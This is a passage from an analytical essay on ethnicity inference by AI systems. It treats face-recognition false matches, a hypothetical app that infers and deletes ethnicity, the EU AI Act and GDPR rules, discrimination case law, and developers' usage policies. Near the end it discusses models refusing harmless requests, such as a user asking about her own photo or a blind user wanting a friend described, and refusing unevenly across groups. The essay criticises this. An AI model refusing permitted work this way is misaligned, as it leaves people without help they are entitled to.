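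Unequal treatment doesn't fully explain the harm, though, because a government that filled its camps with a million people picked at random would treat everyone alike and do just as much harm.

### Errors without a category

Software can also fail some groups more than others even when neither it nor its user has assigned anyone an ethnicity. A typical face recognition system turns each face into a list of numbers and reports a match when two lists are closer together than a set threshold. If the system was trained on few dark-skinned faces, it may give two dark-skinned strangers similar lists. The same threshold then produces more false matches for dark-skinned people.

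Alvi Choudhury told *The Guardian* that police arrested him in February for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage. In November 2026, Britain's police inspectorate warned of such arrests. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), inspectors found that the algorithm for searching stored images is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some investigators did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

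The size of the gap depends on the system and its settings. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) gives a false positive rate of 9.9 percent for Black women, the highest it cites from research on police systems. CaraComp sells face comparison software, and the figure would change with the threshold, so it is a poor guide to the error rate on an officer's phone. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) provides older but more solid evidence on a related task. They tested commercial programs that guess gender and found error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

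Error explains Choudhury's arrest, and unequal treatment explains why such arrests should worry some groups more than others. Privacy explains a little, because the search used photographs that police had no right to keep. The racialization account does not explain the match itself, because nobody inferred an ethnicity. The case is not strictly a counterexample, since the account is about demographic inference. Racialization could still have influenced earlier decisions about whose faces to collect for training or whom to arrest and photograph. But a developer who stopped all demographic inference would not prevent this harm, and would find it harder to measure because an audit needs demographic labels.

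### An inference that nobody uses

Suppose a photo app infers from a user's picture that she is Chinese, and she would describe herself the same way. No part of the app uses the inference, nobody sees it, and the app deletes it a second later.

On most of the accounts, nothing is wrong, because the label is correct, no one holds a belief about her, she receives no picture of herself, and the app treats her as it treats everyone. The same is true on the racialization account. The only remaining objections concern consent and privacy, and under contextual integrity the answer depends on who counts as a recipient. She gave the company her photograph for one purpose, and the company derived a further fact from it. If the company counts as the recipient of that fact, the flow of information broke the norms under which she shared the picture. If a recipient has to be someone who could learn the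 fact, no flow took place.

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house, naps in your bed and leaves everything as it was. He has not made you worse off, but he has wronged you, because it was up to you whether to let him in. The app may have wronged its user in the same way, especially if its makers had promised not to analyse her face, but it hasn't harmed her. Even the wrong is debatable, because people guess strangers' ethnicity on the bus every day and forget it, and hardly anyone considers that an offence.

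Small changes to the imagined case could make it harmful. If the app keeps the inference for a year, someone could steal, demand or buy it. If the user finds out, she may post fewer pictures. She also has to trust the company's claim that the app doesn't use the inference. Even specialists would find that hard to check, because a model can hold information about ethnicity that never appears in its answers. A ban on needless inference can therefore make sense even though the imagined case is harmless, just as a ban on entering other people's houses without permission makes sense even though some intruders do no harm.

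In the table, "yes" means that an account identifies the main thing that went wrong. "Partly" means that it identifies something real but leaves out much of what matters. "Probably" means that the verdict depends on officers having chosen people by ethnicity. The table uses the strict form of the racialization account, which requires both attribution and action. The app in the last column did no harm, so that column concerns a possible wrong.

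| Account | Uyghur alarms | Identity denied | ImageNet Roulette | Police phone scans | False match | Inferred and deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Missing consent | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Privacy as contextual integrity (Nissenbaum) | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Wronging by a belief (Rima Basu) | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
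| Misrecognition as damage to identity (Taylor) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Misrecognition as unequal standing (Fraser) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Probably | No | No |
| Unequal treatment as such | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Racialization | Yes | No | Partly | Probably | No | No |

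## Do laws and developers' rules target the label or its use?

Lawmakers and AI developers have written rules against inferring ethnicity and rules against treating people worse because of it. In the Ontario commission's terms, the first kind forbids sorting people and the second forbids acting on the result. A ban on inferring ethnicity from faces would stop Uyghur alarms, which alert police when a camera identifies someone as Uyghur, but it would also stop a photo app that inferred a user's ethnicity and deleted it a second later. A ban on treating people worse because of their ethnicity would allow the app, but would apply to the alarms only after the police had acted.

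### The EU's ban on inferring race from the body

Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists practices that the EU forbids outright. Article 5(1)(g) concerns biometric categorisation, the Act's term for placing people in categories on the basis of their biometric data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, divide the ban into five conditions, and it applies only if all five hold:

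1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system is a biometric categorisation system.
3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so from their biometric data.
5. Its aim is to work out one of a short list of traits: race, religion or philosophical belief, politics, union membership, sex life and sexual orientation.

None of the ban's conditions mentions a stereotype or bad treatment. The Commission justifies the ban by what may follow, such as refusing people a service because of the race they are considered to be. The EU therefore forbids the second step, labeling people by race, to prevent the fourth, treating them badly. The ban applies regardless of accuracy, even to products that don't work, since one of the Commission's examples is a system that claims to deduce race from a voice.

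The third condition excludes software that categorises a whole group without analysing its members individually. The Commission's guidelines treat "attribute estimation", which counts people by age, gender or ethnicity from their faces, height or hair, as individual categorisation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* seems to treat it as group categorisation. The Commission's reading makes more sense, because software that reports that 30 percent of visitors are Black has normally classified each visitor first.

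Under the fourth condition, biometric data can come from a person's face, voice, walk or typing rhythm. The guidelines exclude clothes and accessories, such as scarves and crosses. The ban would therefore not cover a camera that picked out women in headscarves, although strangers often classify a woman as Muslim because of her headscarf. It would also not cover a model that reacted to a turban, as some models that guessed people's jobs from photographs did.

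The ban does not cover names or writing either. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), software that infers emotions from the rhythm of someone's keystrokes uses biometric data, but software that infers them from the typed text does not. By the same reasoning, the ban does not cover BISG, Gemini's guesses about voters from their names, or the penalty that Törnberg's models gave to written African American English. A program that deduces a woman's race from a recording of her voicemail breaks the rule, but one that deduces it from a transcript does not, even if it relies on the same grammar.

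### Race, skin colour and ethnic origin

The fifth condition is narrow. According to the 2025 guidelines, the ban does not cover a system that categorises people by skin or eye colour, or one that analyses crime victims' DNA for their origin. Software may apparently sort people by skin tone as long as it doesn't aim to infer race, and that would be enough for a nightclub that wanted to keep Black guests out. A court might decide that such a system in effect infers race, and discrimination law would still apply to the nightclub.

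The Act also separates race from ethnic origin. EU data protection law protects "racial or ethnic origin", while Article 5(1)(g) lists only race. In its 2026 draft, the Commission concludes that inferring race from biometric data is illegal but that inferring ethnic origin is "high-risk", meaning it is legal if the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. The draft's example is airport cameras that capture travellers' faces and gait, infer traits such as ethnic origin, and sort travellers to build passenger profiles or support "targeted operational measures".

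The line between race and ethnicity is hard to draw in practice. Official American records have treated Hispanic sometimes as a race and sometimes as an ethnicity, so the same output could fall on either side. A vendor might move a product from banned to regulated by replacing "Black" with "West African". Under the draft's interpretation, even an alert for Uyghurs might be legal in Europe, since most people would call Uyghurs an ethnic group. A court could avoid that result by reading "race" to include any group that people treat as a line of descent, which is close to Hochman's definition, or by finding that the alert infers religion.

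The draft guidelines may change. The European Commission's web page introducing them, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), is dated 19 May. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, comments closed on 23 June and there was no formal timetable for adoption. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding force.

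### Exceptions, penalties and enforcement

The definition of biometric categorisation excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The Commission's examples are filters that let shoppers preview a product on their own face. Inferring users' politics from their photographs to send them political messages is not exempt.

A second exception covers labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. It is partly meant to protect people, because developers can't check that their data represent every group without knowing which faces belong to which group. The guidelines allow labelling to keep a hiring algorithm from disadvantaging an ethnic group, and sorting patients' pictures by skin colour to help diagnose cancer. Whether the exception would cover the LAION-400M labels depends on whether the team lawfully acquired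 the pictures, which others had collected from the web. A separate exclusion covers systems that researchers develop and use solely for science.

The text also exempts "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The Commission takes this to cover datasets that the police have lawfully acquired, although the wording alone could let them sort passers-by by race. Its examples involve filtering suspected child abuse images by gender, age, eye and hair colour or scars to identify victims, and none involves race. A live alarm on a street camera would probably not qualify on the Commission's reading, although a government could argue otherwise. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security.

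A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the opening post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series. The 7 percent limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

The ban has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it only took effect on 2 August 2026. In May, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), member states were still designating the authorities to enforce it. Most member states saw no need to change the list of banned practices, and many said they had little experience to judge it by. The Commission also received 547 responses to a public consultation. The concerns it decided to monitor from these responses included emotion recognition in migration control and AI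 companions, but not ethnicity inferred from names or writing.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. None of the eight main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) is to Article 5(1)(g). The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced that two new bans, on sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent and on child abuse material, took effect this month. The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk uses, including biometric categorisation, to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A public airport that installed the draft's cameras in early 2027 could therefore run them for more than three years before those duties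 applied.

### Inferred ethnicity under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more than the AI Act's ban because it applies to names and writing as well as biometric data. Article 9 forbids processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent.

The Court of Justice decided in August 2022, in case C-184/20, that this protection covers data from which someone can deduce a protected trait as well as data that state it. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and the authorities published parts of the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A reader can deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from that name. In its 2023 ruling on Meta (C-252/21), which the Future of Privacy Forum also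 discusses, the Court added that it doesn't matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was looking for it.

A lender in the EU that ran its customers' surnames through a formula like BISG would be processing data about ethnic origin, even for customers the formula misclassified. The law protects both assigned and self-identified ethnicity, and it applies whichever of them the label matches.

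Read literally, the ruling covers most surnames and nearly all photographs of faces, because someone could guess ethnicity from them. The EU data protection authorities' 2020 guidelines on video cameras are narrower, treating ordinary footage as sensitive only when someone processes it to deduce a protected trait. That test works for explicit inference but gives no clear answer when a chatbot recommends a lower salary after reading a user's dialect, because the company has stored no label and may not have tried to deduce one. If the conversation counts as sensitive merely because it could reveal ethnicity, the company needs a legal exception to process nearly every conversation it handles.

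The Court has also distinguished the wrong of assigning an unwanted label from the harm it causes. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate residents' sympathy for political parties from social and demographic data. One man, offended by the party it linked him to, sued for €1,000, although the company had not passed the estimate on. In 2023 the Court held in case C-300/21 that breaking the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. Claimants must show damage, but national courts cannot require that damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Someone distressed by a wrong ethnic label could apparently claim on the same terms.

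Article 9 also restricts audits, and the July amendment is meant to ease that restriction. Previously, the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process ethnicity data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, extends this to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected. The EU's data protection bodies had asked in January for the strict necessity test to stay, as the National Law Review reported, and the amendment keeps it.

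Under these rules, Rotterdam could have tested its welfare model by ethnicity. Airbnb would have a harder time copying Project Lighthouse for European guests. Article 4a covers bias in AI systems, but Project Lighthouse measures bias among human hosts, so Airbnb would need another exception, most likely explicit consent instead of the opt-out it uses in the United States. The measured gap would be unreliable if guests who consented differed from those who didn't, for example because people with bad experiences were keener to take part.

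### People mistreated for an ethnicity they don't have

Discrimination law targets the fourth step. Landlords and employers act on what they perceive, so it matters whether the law protects people they misclassify.

In 2015 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled (C-83/14) that the ban on ethnic discrimination protects people who share a group's worse treatment without sharing its ethnicity. The electricity company CHEZ had mounted meters at about head height in most of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa but six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, saying that people there tampered with them. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and is not Roma, could not read her meter. CHEZ went through all four of the Ontario commission's steps by sorting streets, without labelling any individual.

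The Court was stricter in 2017. A Danish lender demanded extra proof of identity from everyone born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries, including a Danish citizen born in Bosnia. The Court held (C-668/15) that this was not ethnic discrimination, because country of birth alone does not show membership of an ethnic group. Under the same reasoning, a model that reacts to places, like the units Hu and colleagues found, might not count as discriminating by ethnicity.

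Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids treating someone worse "because of a protected characteristic", and the characteristic need not be the victim's own. According to the Act's official notes, the ban also protects people wrongly thought to have the characteristic.

American employment law forbids discrimination because of "such individual's" race or national origin, and courts have disagreed about whether this covers discrimination based on a mistaken guess. In 2004 a federal court in Tennessee rejected a claim by a worker whom colleagues had wrongly taken to be Indian or Middle Eastern. In 2007 a federal appeals court sided with an Indian-born car salesman whose colleagues had called him "Taliban" and "Arab", holding that the harassers did not have to identify his actual origin. Another appeals court had already let the estate of a white man sue under the constitution's guarantee of equal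 protection, over claims that Arizona police cut short a search for him because they took him for Native American.

Under the Tennessee approach, an employer who used an inaccurate classifier to reject Arab applicants would be liable to the Arabs it rejected but not to the Italians it mistook for Arabs, although it rejected both for the same reason. The account of harm as unequal treatment also leaves out the Italians if it covers only actual members of the targeted group.

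Discrimination law can also apply to a model that never assigns a label. The EU and Britain forbid indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral-looking practice that puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage without good reason. A hiring tool that marked down speakers of a particular dialect could fall under this rule whether or not it connected the dialect with an ethnicity. American employment law has a similar rule, but the federal credit rules that took effect in July no longer include one.

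### What developers forbid

Developers' terms of use overlap with the AI Act, partly because the Commission's 2025 guidelines ask providers of general-purpose systems to exclude banned uses in their terms and to act when they learn of misuse. Under the 2026 draft, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte, a general-purpose model can count as high-risk if its documentation does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A developer therefore has a reason to rule out inferring ethnic origin from photographs too. Companies revise these terms often, so the table gives the date of each version.

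| Developer and document | What it forbids | Step it targets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies, October 2025 | Classifying people by personal traits or biometric data, including inferring sensitive attributes | Sorting |
| Anthropic, usage policy update, 2024 | Analysing biometric data to infer traits such as race or religious belief | Sorting, from the body |
| Google, generative AI policy, December 2024 | Using biometrics without legally required consent; automated decisions that harm people's rights in areas such as hiring and housing, without human supervision | Mainly acting |
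| Meta, Llama 3.2 acceptable use policy, 2024 | Inferring sensitive information about individuals, including demographic information, without the legal right to do so | Sorting |

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so it can't see what people do with a copy on their own computers. It did not license the versions that accept images to people or companies based in the EU.

These documents bind the customer but don't determine what a model will answer. Dasanaike used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, to classify voters by ethnicity from their names, a use that OpenAI's wording appears to cover. Researchers have used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the ethnicity of people in generated pictures, a use that Google's policy doesn't mention.

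OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o describes a rule for the model itself, though it applies to voices. OpenAI trained the model to refuse questions it judged a recording can't answer, including those about the speaker's race, intelligence or criminal history, and to hedge its answers about accent or nationality. The share of correct responses rose from 60 to 84 percent. Unusually, the rule covers both sorting and attribution. But it applies only when a user asks such a question, so it doesn't stop the model from changing its advice based on a user's accent. It also lets the model guess at nationality, which can encourage the assumption that someone is in the country illegally.

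Suppose a user uploads her own photograph and asks what ethnicity she looks. As worded, OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules seem to count against answering, since neither makes a clear exception for a user's own picture. Google's rules don't prohibit an answer, and Meta's allow one if the law does. The AI Act places no duties on a private person who uses a system for herself, but the system's provider still has duties. The GDPR would accept her explicit consent, but Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has no exception for consent, and the Future of Privacy Forum wants further guidance on this conflict. Answering one such question probably doesn't make a chatbot a system "for the purpose of" categorising people. If that is right, a model could tell her how strangers in a particular country might classify her, and add that a photograph can't show how she identifies.

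### What the rules block and what they miss

A refusal in that case protects nobody, since she asked the question and only she sees the answer. Refusals can also do harm when a blind user wants a friend described, and some models refuse more often for some groups than for others. The AI Act's exception for datasets prevents the worst of the conflict with audits, but auditors who study people's decisions have fewer options than those who study software.

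| Rule | Step it targets | Covers names and writing | Requires worse treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(g) | Sorting | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(d), on predicting crime | Attribution | Yes | No |
| GDPR, Article 9 | Sorting | Yes | No |
| EU and British discrimination law | Acting | Yes | Yes |
| American employment law | Acting | Yes, though courts differ on mistaken guesses | Yes |

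Laws and developers' rules address the attribution of traits least. The main exception is Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, which bans AI that predicts whether people will commit crimes solely from profiling or personality traits. A police tool that rated faces for criminality would probably violate this ban whether or not it inferred ethnicity. No similar ban covers tools that judge people lazy, unintelligent or unsuited to lead.

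Rules that target labels can miss the penalty for African American English. No one asks the model for an ethnicity, so developers' terms and refusals don't apply. The text is not biometric, so the AI Act's ban doesn't apply either, and it is uncertain whether the GDPR does. That leaves discrimination law, under which a rejected applicant has to show that the tool disadvantages a group. She needs results broken down by ethnicity to show this, but the company may never have collected them, because the law discourages it from holding such data and Article 4a allows a check for bias without requiring one.
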